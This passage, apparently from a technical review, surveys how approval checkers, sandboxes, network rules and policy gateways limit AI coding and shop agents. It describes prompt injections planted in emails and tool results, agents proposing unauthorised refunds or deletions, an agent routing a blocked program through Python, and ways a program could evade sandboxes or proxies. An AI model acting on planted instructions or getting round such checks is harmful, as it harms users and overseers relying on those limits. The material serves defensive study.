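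It is debatable whether all these approvals were the checker's mistakes. Under Anthropic's rules, anything the agent chose for itself is unauthorised, so a strict checker would have blocked every object the user had not named, including the correct choices. The user would then be back to answering questions. When the limits are unclear, asking the user is probably better than guessing whether to approve or block, though the researchers did not measure how often a checker would have to ask.

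#### What happens when the user states the rule

The researchers next sent the recorded actions back to each product's checker with the missing limits added to the request.

| Product | Misses, original request | Misses, limits stated | False blocks, original request | False blocks, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

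Unlike a stricter setting, stating the limits reduced both kinds of error, because it helped the checkers tell acceptable actions from unacceptable ones.

Stronger models did not make up for the missing rules. A more powerful checker missed 82 of Codex's 84 out-of-scope actions, compared with 77 for the standard one. This differs from OpenAI's finding that more capable models are better at recognising both danger and the user's intention, probably because OpenAI's tests gave the models more information. In Claude Code, misses fell from 10 to 1 with Opus 5.5 because the model refused to answer any second-stage requests, and Claude Code treats a missing answer as a block. False blocks on another set of 224 authorised actions rose from 23 to 134.

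Yang and colleagues tested nine models in a single checking procedure modelled on Qwen Code's and found that access to tool results helped only when the limits on the agent's actions were stated. With the original requests, the models missed an average of 58% of out-of-scope actions without tool results and 62% with them. With the limits stated, they missed 9% without tool results and 2% with them.

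The tool results mattered most for cancelling jobs, where the command often contains only a number. Even when the models knew the user's limits, they missed 60% of out-of-scope cancellations without the tool results and 4% with them. A checker that never reads tool results is therefore protected from instructions planted there, but is much less accurate on this kind of action. A harness might avoid some of that loss by looking up each job's owner and passing only that fact to the checker. The study didn't test this on its own, since it added such facts only after supplying the full tool results.

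Some errors persisted even when the checker identified an action as unauthorised. Codex's checker rates both the user's authorisation for an action and the action's risk. In one run with the limits stated, it gave a low authorisation rating to 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions. It blocked all 46 that it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk, usually because the action was reversible or small. For example, it might approve deleting a single file that belongs to a colleague. Clearer instructions from the user won't fix this, so the checker's policy has to require permission even for low-risk actions.

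Stating the limits helped the agents even more than the checkers. When the researchers reran every task with the limits in the request, none of the three agents proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. Claude Code reached the correct final state in 94% of tasks, up from 25%, and Codex did so in 99%, up from 34%. Qwen Code improved only from 21% to 49%, mostly because it kept attempting other actions that its checker denied.

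These results apply to complete instructions, which are rare in practice. The researchers wrote the limits from the answer key and didn't test partial or mistaken ones. Users can still get some of the benefit by naming the exact object they want changed. Agents proposed out-of-scope actions in at most 3% of cases when the request named the exact object, compared with 31% to 75% for the vaguest requests. Companies can also put recurring limits in the standing rules that both Claude Code and Codex allow. The shop, for example, could add a rule that caps a refund at the price of the damaged item.

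### Feedback that lets the agent revise a step

How much an explanation for a refusal helps an agent depends on what the explanation contains. In *ToolSafe*, Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, TS-Guard, to examine each proposed tool call along with the user's request and the agent's earlier steps. It writes a short analysis and then judges whether the request is harmful, whether the call is linked to a planted instruction, and how safe the call is. In training, the model earned a reward of one third for each correct judgment. When TS-Guard flags a call, the agent receives the analysis and all three judgments, then tries again.

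The researchers compared this feedback system with LlamaFirewall, a guardrail system from Meta that ends the run when it detects an attack. Both used TS-Guard to judge the agent's actions. With an agent running on GPT-4o, attacks on the AgentDojo benchmark succeeded 56% of the time without a guardrail and about 1% of the time with either system. The agent completed 27% of its legitimate tasks without a guardrail, 21% with LlamaFirewall, and 43% with the feedback system. Some of the difference may come from LlamaFirewall's separate input filter, which the feedback system did not have.

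Another experiment, on a different prompt-injection benchmark, changed only how much the agent was told. Attacks succeeded 26% of the time when the agent received just the safety rating and 7% when it received the full explanation. With the full explanation, it also completed slightly more of its legitimate tasks. Suppose the shop's agent tries to pay the account named in the courier's email. If the agent is told that the account came from a planted instruction, it has a reason to go back to the one in the order record, whereas if it is told only that the payment is "unsafe", it might try a different amount.

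ToolSafe did much worse when a competing team retested it on other agents. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that, with ToolSafe on three agents, attacks hidden in tool results succeeded 3% to 10% of the time, but the agents completed only 10% to 16% of their legitimate tasks. Without a guardrail, the agent running on Kimi 2.5 completed 58%. The researchers argue that ToolSafe's hints are too general, often amounting to advice to try a safer tool.

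Their own system, TRIAD, uses a guardrail that can let the agent proceed, refuse a harmful task, or tell the agent to revise its plan so that it drops the planted instruction and keeps the user's goal. On the same three agents, attacks succeeded 6% to 8% of the time and the agents completed 62% to 81% of their tasks. One more round settled 93% of the requests for revision.

The third option works only if the guardrail applies it to the right actions. When the researchers replaced their own model in TRIAD with TS-Guard, one agent completed fewer than 1% of its tasks. Training the guardrail to ask for revisions also made it slightly more permissive. Across four agents, training raised task completion from 27% to 73%, but it also raised the success rate of attacks hidden in tool results from 5.4% to 7.8%. Sun and colleagues altered the benchmark for their tests, so their exact figures are not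 comparable with those in *ToolSafe*.

### Showing the checker what a command does

Even a checker with accurate information about what the user permits can misjudge what a command will do. Programmers often type `make clean` to delete temporary files before rebuilding a program. But the command runs whatever instructions the project's Makefile lists under `clean`, and these may also delete the source code and its history. A checker that reads only the command can't detect this.

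Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, deal with this by running the command before deciding whether to allow it. Their system, Caper, works in five steps:

1. Save a snapshot of the sandbox in which the agent is working.
2. Run the command there with network access switched off, and hold back its output from the agent.
3. Record the files it changes, the secrets it reads and the connections it attempts.
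4. Give a short report of these effects to a language model, which compares them with the user's task.
5. Keep the changes if the model approves. Otherwise, restore the snapshot and tell the agent why.

One test task asks the agent to update a database by running `make migrate`, which also deletes three tables. Auto mode allowed the command because the user had asked for exactly that. Caper's report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, so its checker blocked the command, citing possible data loss. The agent then backed up the database and ran only the update.

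The researchers used two sets of tasks. SABER has 682 ordinary development requests that can lead to harm if the agent carries them out naively. YoloFS-Ext has 102 tasks in which a tool secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each of these 102 tasks has a "safe twin" with the same request and command but a harmless tool.

| System | SABER tasks ending in harm | YoloFS-Ext dangerous tasks ending in harm | Safe twins blocked |
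|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7% | 71.6% | – |
| TS-Guard | 18.8% | 94.1% | 8.8% |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| Caper in the researchers' own harness | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The clearest comparison is between auto mode and Caper inside Claude Code, where both used the same agent and the same checker model and differed only in approval method. Neither the agent's model nor the checker's was Anthropic's, so the table doesn't give the error rates of auto mode as Anthropic sells it.

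The checker worked better with a command's observed effects than with predicted ones. When a language model predicted the effects from the command and the files it used, only 3.9% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. But the checker also blocked 61.8% of the matching safe tasks, because it could not determine from the predictions whether they were safe. With observed effects, it blocked 1% of the safe tasks.

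The timing of the decision also mattered. A system called YoloFS shows the agent a summary of its changes after each command and lets it undo them. With YoloFS, 35.3% of the dangerous tasks still ended in harm, largely because the agent often failed to undo the damage. Undoing a command also can't retrieve a password that has already left the computer.

Caper adds little time. Its checker takes about three seconds per decision with or without the report, and the sandbox adds about half a second to each approved command. However, on SABER, the agent safely completed 48.6% of tasks with Caper, compared with 57.4% without any approval step, partly because it declined or paused more often.

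The method also doesn't supply missing permissions. A report could show that a command deletes a colleague's experiment files, but the checker would still have to determine whether the user allows that. The hidden deletions in YoloFS-Ext are easier to judge, since hardly anyone who asks for a deployment wants their source code overwritten. The checker did even better there when it saw only the command and its effects, without the user's request, so these tasks are a weak test of how it would handle unclear permissions.

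An attacker might also defeat Caper. A malicious program could detect the sandbox and do no harm until it runs outside it, or spread the damage over several commands that each look harmless. Wu and colleagues did not test such attacks.

Some actions can't have a trial run, because restoring a snapshot only reverses changes inside the sandbox. The shop could try out a command that edits its order database, but it can't send $180 to a customer and then get the money back by restoring a snapshot. For payments and emails, the checker has to decide from the details of the proposed call, so those details need to include the price of the teapot and the account on the order.

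## Fixed limits: sandboxes, permissions and network rules

A payment can't have a trial run, but the shop can still guarantee that no single refund exceeds $500, regardless of what the agent proposes or its checker decides. The payment software refuses any larger amount. This limit doesn't depend on a model's judgment, so no wording in a courier's email can change it. However, it can't detect a bad action under the limit, such as a $40 refund for a teapot that never broke.

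*From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) quotes the computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder, who argued in 1975 that a program should have only the privileges its job requires, a principle engineers call least privilege, and that a system should refuse access unless someone has granted it. According to the paper, coding agents routinely violate both principles. Once installed, they have access to the user's files, passwords and network connection, even though they also read text from strangers.

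### What enforces each limit

| Limit | What it controls | What enforces it | Legitimate work it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path restriction | Which folders a command can change or read | The operating system | Installing a tool outside the project folder |
| Read-only mode | Whether the agent can make lasting changes | The operating system or the harness | Any task that asks for an edit |
| Network isolation | Which sites a command can contact | The operating system, usually with a proxy that relays permitted connections | Downloading a software package |
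| Command allowlist | Which commands can run, or can run without approval | The harness | A harmless command that nobody listed |
| Command denylist | Which commands can't run | The harness | A proper use of a listed command, such as deleting temporary files |
| Spending cap | The size of a payment, or a running total | A gateway or the payment service | A large refund that the customer is owed |
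| Narrow credential | What the agent's password or access token opens | The service that accepts it, or a proxy that holds the real one | Work on an account the credential doesn't cover |

Unlike a checker that reads commands, limits in the operating system also apply to every program a command starts. If those limits allow changes only inside the project, the operating system will block `make clean` from deleting files elsewhere, even if nobody anticipated the deletion. It will still allow `make clean` to delete files inside the project.

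By default, Codex can change files only in its working folder and has no network access. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, some folders inside the working folder stay read-only, including the one that holds the project's version history. Claude Code's sandbox similarly protects Claude Code's settings files, because a command that could edit them could give itself more permissions.

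Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* argues that a sandbox needs both path limits and network limits because each depends on the other. Claude Code's sandbox lets commands read most of the computer by default, including files that contain passwords, unless the user blocks them. A network limit can stop a command from sending those passwords anywhere. Without a path limit, though, a command could add code to a startup file, and that code would later run outside the sandbox with full network access.

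According to Anthropic's documentation for the sandbox, a command inside it has no direct route to the internet. The command has to go through a proxy outside the sandbox, which checks the name of the requested site against a list of permitted sites. Most database programs don't use the proxy, so they can't connect even to a site on the list. The proxy also relies on the name the command gives and doesn't read encrypted traffic by default, so a hostile program may be able to reach another site by giving a permitted name.

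The safest arrangement is for the agent never to hold the real credential. When Claude Code runs on Anthropic's servers, for example, it has a limited credential for uploading code. A proxy outside the sandbox checks that the upload is going to the permitted branch, then attaches the real access token. OpenAI's cloud version of Codex makes secrets available while it prepares the environment and removes them before the agent starts. Neither arrangement prevents the agent from uploading bad code to the permitted branch.

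Many products lack these protections or leave them off. *Harness Engineering* (2026) examined the source code of eleven agent systems and found that five had no built-in sandbox in July 2026. Claude Code's sandbox is off by default and covers only shell commands. If the sandbox can't start, for instance because a component is missing, Claude Code by default runs the commands without it.

### A refund cap in the shop

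*Understanding Cedar policies*, from Amazon's cloud computing business AWS, gives the example of a rule that lets one employee, John, process refunds below $500. The rule is written in Cedar, a language for access rules, and a gateway enforces it. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, the gateway runs outside the agent's code and checks every tool call that passes through it against the rules. It refuses any call that no rule permits, and a rule that forbids a call overrides any rule that permits it.

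Even a rule this short can be slightly wrong. The requirement is "$500 or less", but the rule permits only amounts under $500, so it would refuse a refund of exactly $500. A single test would reveal the mistake and a one-character change would fix it permanently, whereas Anthropic has no such fix for a checker that misreads "Clean up the PR".

The choice of number matters more. The table shows what two caps would do in the shop.

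| Proposed refund | $500 cap | $50 cap |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000, because the customer told the agent to ignore its rules | Refused | Refused |
| $180 for a $40 teapot | Paid | Refused |
| $120 for a vase that did break | Paid | Refused |
| $40 to the account planted in the courier's email | Paid | Paid |
| $40 for a teapot that is intact | Paid | Paid |

The lower cap stops the overeager refund but also stops the refund for the vase. The shop could avoid this by having the payment service look up the damaged item and cap the refund at that item's price. This is still a fixed rule, but it works only if the agent has named the right item.

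A cap on each refund doesn't limit how many refunds an agent can make. InfoQ (2026), a software news site, explains that Cedar evaluates one request at a time and can't describe a sequence, so an agent could pay $40 twenty-five times. Dogwood, a newer AWS language, can also use earlier events in the session. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* gives a rule that blocks transfers once the total within five minutes reaches 3,000. If an agent makes three transfers of 1,000 in that time, the gateway allows the first two and refuses the third.

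In another AWS example, a rule permits a transfer only to an account that an earlier lookup returned. This would stop the refund to the planted account without anyone having to judge whether the email is suspicious, provided the lookup reads the shop's order database and not the email.

These totals start again with each session, and AWS warns that a caller who controls the session number can reset them. If the shop opens a new session for every conversation, a customer can get a new allowance by starting another chat. The shop has to set a daily limit per customer in the payment system, which keeps its records between sessions.

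### What HarnessSecurity-Bench found

*HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 40 coding harnesses and sorted their security features into ten mechanisms: automatic approval, network isolation, command allowlists, command denylists, permissions for MCP tools, prompt-injection filters, path restrictions, read-only mode, audit logs and project trust. Project trust means that the harness ignores a downloaded project's settings and instructions until the user marks the project as trusted.

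Two human researchers and three language models rated every mechanism in every harness, for a total of 400 ratings. They confirmed that the mechanism existed in 205 cases and was absent in 83. The evidence was too thin or contradictory to decide the other 112, which included more than half of the ratings for closed-source products. Of the 205 confirmed mechanisms, 109 were off by default.

That count makes the defaults look slightly worse than they are, because it includes 26 harnesses in which automatic approval is off by default, which is the safer setting. Excluding automatic approval, 83 of 175 mechanisms (47%) were off by default. Read-only mode was off by default in 30 of the 31 harnesses that had it, which is expected because it stops an agent from writing code.

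#### The 2,500 trials

The researchers then tested nine of the mechanisms, leaving out audit logs, on Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI, gptme, Qwen Code and GitHub Copilot. All six ran the same model, GLM-5.2. Each of the 23 coding tasks combined a legitimate request with planted material that presented a harmful step as routine, such as a note saying the agent must upload an access token before release. The users in these tasks were honest, so the benchmark covers third-party attacks but not misuse.

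After each trial, ordinary software ran tests on the result. Some checked whether the agent had done the requested work, and others checked whether the harm had occurred, such as an outside server receiving a planted secret. The percentages below are shares of these tests, not of whole tasks. They include only harnesses in which the researchers could compare results with the mechanism on and off.

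| Mechanism | Harnesses compared | Attack success, off | Attack success, on | Work completed, off | Work completed, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network isolation | 6 | 57.1% | 0.8% | 90.9% | 66.4% |
| Read-only mode | 6 | 8.3% | 0.8% | 69.8% | 35.8% |
| Command allowlist | 6 | 98.1% | 50.0% | 99.2% | 97.7% |
| Command denylist | 4 | 41.7% | 1.3% | 94.6% | 99.8% |
| Path restriction | 4 | 95.0% | 46.9% | 81.6% | 81.9% |
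| MCP permissions | 6 | 82.2% | 54.2% | 73.3% | 73.9% |
| Project trust | 5 | 75.3% | 40.3% | 100% | 80.0% |
| Prompt-injection filter | 1 | 26.7% | 23.3% | 85.0% | 83.1% |

Network isolation and read-only mode stopped nearly all the attacks, but they also prevented much of the requested work. Almost all of the lost work needed the capability that had been removed. With the network off, the agents failed 162 more tests of the requested work, and 161 of those involved a network connection. In one task, the agent had to download a software package whose installation also sent data to the attacker, so blocking the download prevented both the installation and the data transfer.

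The allowlists had little downside but let half the attacks through. In one trial, Qwen Code's allowlist blocked a harmful program, but the agent then ran it through Python, which was on the list. Results varied widely between products. With allowlists on, the attack success rate fell from 100% to 23% in Claude Code but only from 100% to 95% in gptme.

Denylists appear to have improved the agent's work because some attacks also damaged that work. For example, planted text told the agent to copy a secret signing key into its report, which made the report fail. Using a denylist to block the copy protected both the key and the report.

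Project trust reduced the amount of work completed only because Gemini CLI refused to start in an untrusted folder and so completed nothing. The other four harnesses completed as much work as they did without project trust, and the success rate of attacks on them fell from 76% to 50%.

#### Why the table is not a ranking

Zhu and colleagues wrote separate tasks and attacks for each mechanism, so each row describes a different test. Read-only mode could lower attack success by at most 8.3 percentage points, because few of its attacks succeeded without it, while the allowlist could lower it by up to 98 points. The allowlist produced a larger drop than the denylist (48 points against 40), but it stopped only 49% of the attacks that had been succeeding, while the denylist stopped 97%. Neither comparison shows which would do better against the same attack.

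The denylist result also comes from only two tasks. In one of them the attack never succeeded even with the denylist off, so the whole improvement comes from the other, the task with the signing key. A denylist can only block commands that somebody thought to list, and the one in gptme, which users can't turn off, let 80% of the attacks in that task succeed, about as many as the other products did without a denylist.

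The average result for path restrictions also obscures large differences between products. Attack success fell to zero in Codex and gptme, stayed at 97.5% in Claude Code and hardly changed in Qwen Code. A company choosing a product would learn more from attempting a forbidden write than from checking whether path restrictions are a listed feature.

The absolute rates probably overstate the danger for users of the newest models. GLM-5.2 followed planted instructions very often, but recent Claude models almost never did in the Trajectory Labs test. The attacks differed, so the gap can't be measured exactly.

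#### What "auto-approve" means here

In this benchmark, the harness skips every approval when automatic approval is on. When it is off, a separate language model approves or refuses each request. Turning it on raised attack success from 29.2% to 95.6% and completed work from 77.1% to 95.4%. These increases don't describe the effect of a permission checker such as Claude Code's auto mode, which is closer to the "off" setting despite its name.

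The comparison is therefore between a model reviewer and no reviewer. Results with the same reviewer varied widely between products. Qwen Code completed only half its work but had no successful attacks, while Codex completed 95% of its work and let 82% of attacks succeed. Much of this variation is probably because the products send different actions for approval. In Claude Code, the reviewer cut the attack success rate from 100% to 43% with no loss of work.

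### How OpenAI divides the work

A company can use both fixed limits and judgment, as OpenAI (2026) describes its own staff doing in *Running Codex safely at OpenAI*. Administrators permit two sandbox modes for Codex, one read-only and one that allows changes in the working folders. Employees can't override this, so nobody can give Codex unrestricted access to a computer.

Codex's network rules allow expected sites, such as OpenAI's own, and block others, such as pastebin.com, where anyone can post text. Any unfamiliar site needs approval. Web searches return stored copies of pages, not live ones, which reduces the chance that Codex will read newly planted instructions.

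Command rules similarly let Codex view proposed code changes and read server logs outside the sandbox without approval, because engineers do both constantly and neither changes anything. Other rules block specific dangerous commands or require approval for them. Codex keeps its login credentials in the operating system's protected store, and staff can sign in only through the company's account.

When an agent asks to leave the sandbox and no rule settles the request, it goes to Auto-review, where a model judges it. In OpenAI's April snapshot, the model had to judge only about 7% of actions. Reviewing so few actions saves time and gives the model far fewer chances to stop good work by mistake.

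OpenAI also logs prompts, approvals, tool results and blocked connections. When security software reports something unusual, another AI agent reads these logs to help staff tell an attack from a mistake or normal behaviour. The company doesn't report how often Codex does harm without leaving the sandbox, so its account is better evidence that the arrangement is practical than that it is safe.

### Whether fixed limits should come first

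Anthropic's main argument for putting fixed limits first is that they contain the damage when everything else fails. The company divides an agent's risk into how likely a failure is and how much harm it could do. Better training and classifiers have made failures less likely, but the possible harm grows as companies give agents more access. Fixed limits reduce that harm. For example, a password that was never in the sandbox can't leak from it, whether the failure starts with a user, an attacker or the agent's own mistake.

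Fixed limits are also easier to test because the same request gets the same result every time, whereas Claude Code's checker has produced different results for identical actions. But testing a limit requires knowing what it covers. Willison (2026) complains that sandbox makers rarely provide thorough documentation, which makes it hard to decide how far to trust their sandboxes. The unresolved ratings in the HarnessSecurity-Bench survey suggest he is right.

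Anthropic reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in its internal use, because commands inside the sandbox no longer needed approval. But when the company introduced auto mode, it described sandboxing as "safe but high-maintenance", since someone has to configure each new capability.

Docker, a common tool for running software in containers, doesn't work in Claude Code's sandbox. The documented fix is to run Docker commands outside the sandbox, with the user's full access. Claude could then write a configuration file inside the sandbox and have Docker act on it outside. Each such exception weakens the sandbox, and a user who tires of adding exceptions can turn it off.

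An agent can also do harm through network routes that the rules allow. Anthropic warns that allowing a broad site such as github.com may let an agent leak data, because anyone can have an account there. InfoQ (2026) reports that failures along permitted routes led Anthropic to revise some of its designs.

In the benchmark, agents got much less done when fixed limits removed something the task needed, and only slightly less when they didn't. This is a reason to put fixed limits first for an agent with a narrow job. The shop's agent needs only one database, one payment function and a way to reply, so the shop can block everything else and lose almost nothing. A general coding assistant needs to install packages and run unfamiliar programs, so its limits have to be looser and more depends on judgment.

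One compromise is to vary the limits with the kind of work. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) describes three levels of access. The lowest lets an agent read and search, and the next lets it edit and test inside a sandbox. The highest includes network access, passwords and destructive commands, and the paper calls for a person's approval at that level.

A fixed limit can do little more against misuse than cap the loss. A customer who lies to get a $40 refund on a teapot will succeed under any cap that allows honest customers the same refund. A daily limit of $100 per customer means the lie can work at most twice a day, unless the fraudster opens more accounts.

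## How a check's position decides which actions it sees

A check applies only to the actions that pass through it. A daily refund limit in the payment system applies to every refund the shop pays. If the shop instead puts the same limit in the complaints agent's refund tool, it applies only to refunds made with that tool, and another agent with its own connection to the payment system could exceed the limit.

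Coverage is the share of an agent's possible routes of action that pass through a given check. Published error rates leave it out. If a share c of the dangerous actions reaches a check, and the check misses a share m of those, the share that goes ahead is

1 − c(1 − m).

When 70% of dangerous actions reach the check and it misses 15% of those, about 40% of all dangerous actions go ahead. Halving the miss rate would lower that to about 35%, while raising the share that reaches the check to 90% would lower it to 23.5%. Limited coverage also explains part of auto mode's poor result in the test by Ji and colleagues, where many edits never reached the permission checker.

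### Where OpenAI's kit runs each check

OpenAI's software kit runs input checks only for the first agent and output checks only for the last, so any checking in between depends on tool checks. These can run before or after each tool call, but only for tools the developer has attached them to.

Tool checks also work only with function tools, which the developer writes as ordinary code. They don't cover the kit's hosted tools, such as web search, or its built-in tools for running commands and editing files. OpenAI says they also don't cover handoffs, which pass a conversation to another agent, and that developers can't directly attach a check to a call that uses another agent as a tool.

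Suppose the shop builds its complaints agent with this kit and adds one check of each type. The agent calls the delivery sub-agent as a tool, and the sub-agent uses the hosted web search to read the courier's tracking page.

| Step | How it runs in the kit | Does a check run? |
|---|---|---|
| The complaint arrives | Input to the first agent | Yes, the input check |
| The agent looks up the order | Function tool | No, but the shop could attach one |
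| The agent opens the courier's email | Function tool | No, but the shop could attach one |
| The agent gives the sub-agent a task | Agent called as a tool | No, and the kit has no direct option for one |
| The sub-agent reads the tracking page | Hosted tool | No, because tool checks don't cover hosted tools |
| The sub-agent returns its findings | Agent called as a tool | No, and the kit has no direct option for one |
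| The agent pays the refund | Function tool | Yes, the tool check |
| The agent replies | Output of the last agent | Yes, the output check |

Three of the eight steps have a check. The courier's text can reach an agent only at steps without one, so no check examines the planted line about a different account until the agent proposes a refund.

The shop could close two of the gaps by attaching checks to the functions that look up orders and open emails. It could also run the sub-agent from an ordinary function with checks attached, and fetch the tracking page with its own code.

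Rearranging the agents can change which actions are checked, even if the checks themselves stay the same. If the complaints agent hands the conversation to a refunds agent, the refunds agent gives the final answer, so an output check on the complaints agent never runs. The tool check on the refund function still runs, whichever agent calls it. OpenAI therefore advises developers to put checks next to the tool that creates the side effect.

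Large companies often enforce one policy in several places. *One Policy, Four Interception Points* (2026) lists four: a wrapper around each tool, a gateway in front of an MCP server, a web proxy, and a hook that a coding agent runs before each tool call. In practice, the policy may not work the same way in all four, although these companies assume it will. A call it denies may still go through, a call it allows may be blocked, or the check may leave no record.

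### What a check knows at each position

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) uses one example to show how a check's position changes its decision. A user asks an agent to summarise the week's meetings. One calendar invitation contains a request to send the user's salary information to an outside address, and the agent proposes an email to that address.

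A check next to the model receives the email's recipient and text, but it can't detect that an invitation prompted the email unless another component tracks where the text came from. A wrapper around the email tool can block email to outside recipients, but it can't distinguish this email from one the user requested. A gateway at the email service receives a valid access token and an outside address, so it must either refuse all outside email or allow this one.

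To block the email on the grounds that the user never asked for it, a check must run in the software that coordinates the agents and have a record of where each piece of text came from. But that check may not receive messages that other agents send directly, whereas a check at the email service receives them all. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend using both. Their example is reasoned from how the systems work, so it doesn't show how often either check would be right.

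### Checks when an agent delegates

When an agent delegates work, an action can be checked without the request that should have authorised it. Suppose the customer writes only about a broken teapot, and the main agent tells a sub-agent to check the delivery and cancel the rest of the order. When the sub-agent proposes the cancellation, its checker compares the action with the main agent's instruction, not the customer's message, and finds a match. A check needs the customer's message to detect that nobody asked for a cancellation, and it should run before the sub-agent starts.

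Claude Code checks a sub-agent's work at three points, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. Before the sub-agent starts, the checker reviews the task and can block it. While the sub-agent works, each of its actions is subject to the same rules as the main agent's, regardless of its own settings. After the sub-agent finishes, a return check reviews the work but can only add a warning. Auto mode also ignores any user rule that would let the agent delegate without a check.

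In March 2026, Anthropic described the check at the start, but according to the documentation, versions of Claude Code before 2.1.178 did not evaluate the task description. A company auditing its agents therefore needs to know which version each one runs.

The return check runs after the sub-agent has acted, so it can't undo an action such as sending an email, but it can discourage the main agent from trusting findings that a hostile page has influenced. If a separate safety system blocks the review, Claude Code still returns the findings, with a warning that they are unreviewed. The error rates in Anthropic's March article are for individual actions, so they don't show how often the checks on delegation and return are wrong.

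Blocking messages between agents can also stop legitimate work. *MAS-Guard* (2026) describes a workflow in which one agent had to pass on data from a database. The message looked sensitive, but the workflow required it and the user had authorised it. Blocking it broke the workflow, even though the final email still went out.

A bad delegation does less harm if the sub-agent has few permissions. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends narrowing permissions at each delegation and checking authority again before every privileged action, because an instruction from another agent doesn't prove that anyone authorised it. The shop's delivery sub-agent only has to search the courier's pages, so it shouldn't have the refund function.

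Surapani and colleagues found no such narrowing in any of the three designs they examined. In one of them, Amazon's Bedrock Agents, a collaborating agent has all the permissions of its assigned role, even if the user's task needs only a few.

Some harms arise only when steps are combined. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) gives the example of an analyst who asks a group of agents to summarise a company's liabilities. A retrieval agent may have permission to read each collection of documents, so every access passes its check, even if nobody has authorised a summary that combines them. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and found no mechanism that limits how much information an agent may combine for a given task.

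### When no agent checks the whole result

A team can review every part of a job without any agent taking responsibility for the finished result. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams in which a manager divided the work among eight coders. Every agent in a team ran on the same Anthropic model.

One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked for it to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between cost and safety, which the researchers measured as the share of sepsis cases caught.

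Teams running on Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, scored 59 percentage points lower than single agents on the same model. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. A company can't predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or even from tests of the same team on another task.

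To find out why the teams did worse, the researchers had a model read the record of every run and note whether any agent had tested the complete program, whether any had noticed harm to patients, and whether any had tried to fix it. With Mythos Preview, teams did each of these less often than single agents. Agents that did notice a problem sometimes ignored it, explained it away or treated it as somebody else's job. The researchers call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from studies of why bystanders fail to help in an emergency.

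Across the five models, single agents scored an average of 24 points higher on the sepsis task. Controlling for testing, noticing and fixing reduced the difference to 4 points, so these behaviours may explain 84% of the gap. That figure is probably less reliable than it looks, because the model that labelled the records had been told each run's final score. This could have influenced its labels, although it had to support each one with a quotation. On the recommender task, the same behaviours consistently explained the gap for only one model.

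Having agents review each other's work did not reliably close the gap. Many reviewers considered only one part of the program, which explains some of the failure, but reviewers told to test the whole system for safety did not reliably help either.

The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification for everyone and to make one coder the safety lead, responsible for the finished program and allowed to change any file. This brought the teams close to single-agent scores in almost every case, although teams on Opus 4.6 still fell 8 points short on the recommender. The lead made testing and fixing more common, but the specification did not. The researchers infer that the specification made the coders more cautious in their own parts.

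These agents were team members rather than guardrails in the strict sense, and the tasks deliberately forced a conflict between two goals. Still, the result suggests that at least one of the shop's checks should receive the complaint, order, delivery findings and proposed refund together, and be able to stop the payment.

### Fifteen routes on one machine

The same problem exists inside a single computer. An agent can act by calling a tool, starting a program or opening a network connection, and a check on tool calls may miss the other two. Toyoda and colleagues built guardscope to measure how much each kind of check covers. They identified 15 ways an agent's decision can take effect, including calls to tool servers, programs the agent starts, network connections, delegated work and scheduled jobs.

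The researchers then worked out which routes a check would cover in each of eight arrangements. A gateway relays requests between the agent and its tool servers. The kernel, the core of the operating system, controls every program's access to files and the network. The table counts the routes in each category.

| Placement | Checked | Blocked by network limits | Depends on the setup | Not covered | What the check can read |
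|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 | Nothing |
| Gateway | 1 | 0 | 3 | 11 | The full tool requests it relays |
| Gateway, direct network access blocked | 1 | 1 | 4 | 9 | The same |
| Gateway that also relays calls to local tools, direct network access blocked | 3 | 1 | 4 | 7 | The same |
| Harness's own permission system | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 | Tool name, details of the call and session |
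| Harness permissions plus gateway | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 | All of the above |
| Policy engine inside the agent's process | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 | Details of the call |
| Kernel | 13 | 0 | 1 | 1 | File paths, network addresses and process history |

A check in the kernel covers the most routes but has the least information about what an action means. A check in the harness can read that the agent is trying to refund $180 to a particular account. In the kernel, the same refund shows up only as a connection to the payment provider's address, without the amount or the tool that made it. Kernel records also include activity from programs unrelated to the agent.

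Five of the 15 routes go unchecked at every placement above the kernel, so combining those placements would still miss them. Using a gateway alongside the harness's permissions gives the checks more to inspect but covers no more routes.

#### What the tests measured

The counts in the table come from analysing the designs, and the tests covered only four of the 15 routes. In each test, the researchers replayed 15 actions, several of which used the same route, and compared the check's log with a separate record from the kernel. They used no live language model, so every placement received identical actions.

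Harness permissions and a gateway covered all seven tool calls and none of the other eight actions. ActPlane, which enforces rules in the kernel, also covered seven actions, none of them tool calls. A kernel check covers an action only if the product monitors the right events, so the 13 routes in the table are the most a kernel product could cover.

The two arrangements together would have covered 14 of the 15 actions. The researchers tested them separately, but the results support their advice to combine a check in the harness with one in the kernel. Most of the products they classified cover less, and gateways are the largest group.

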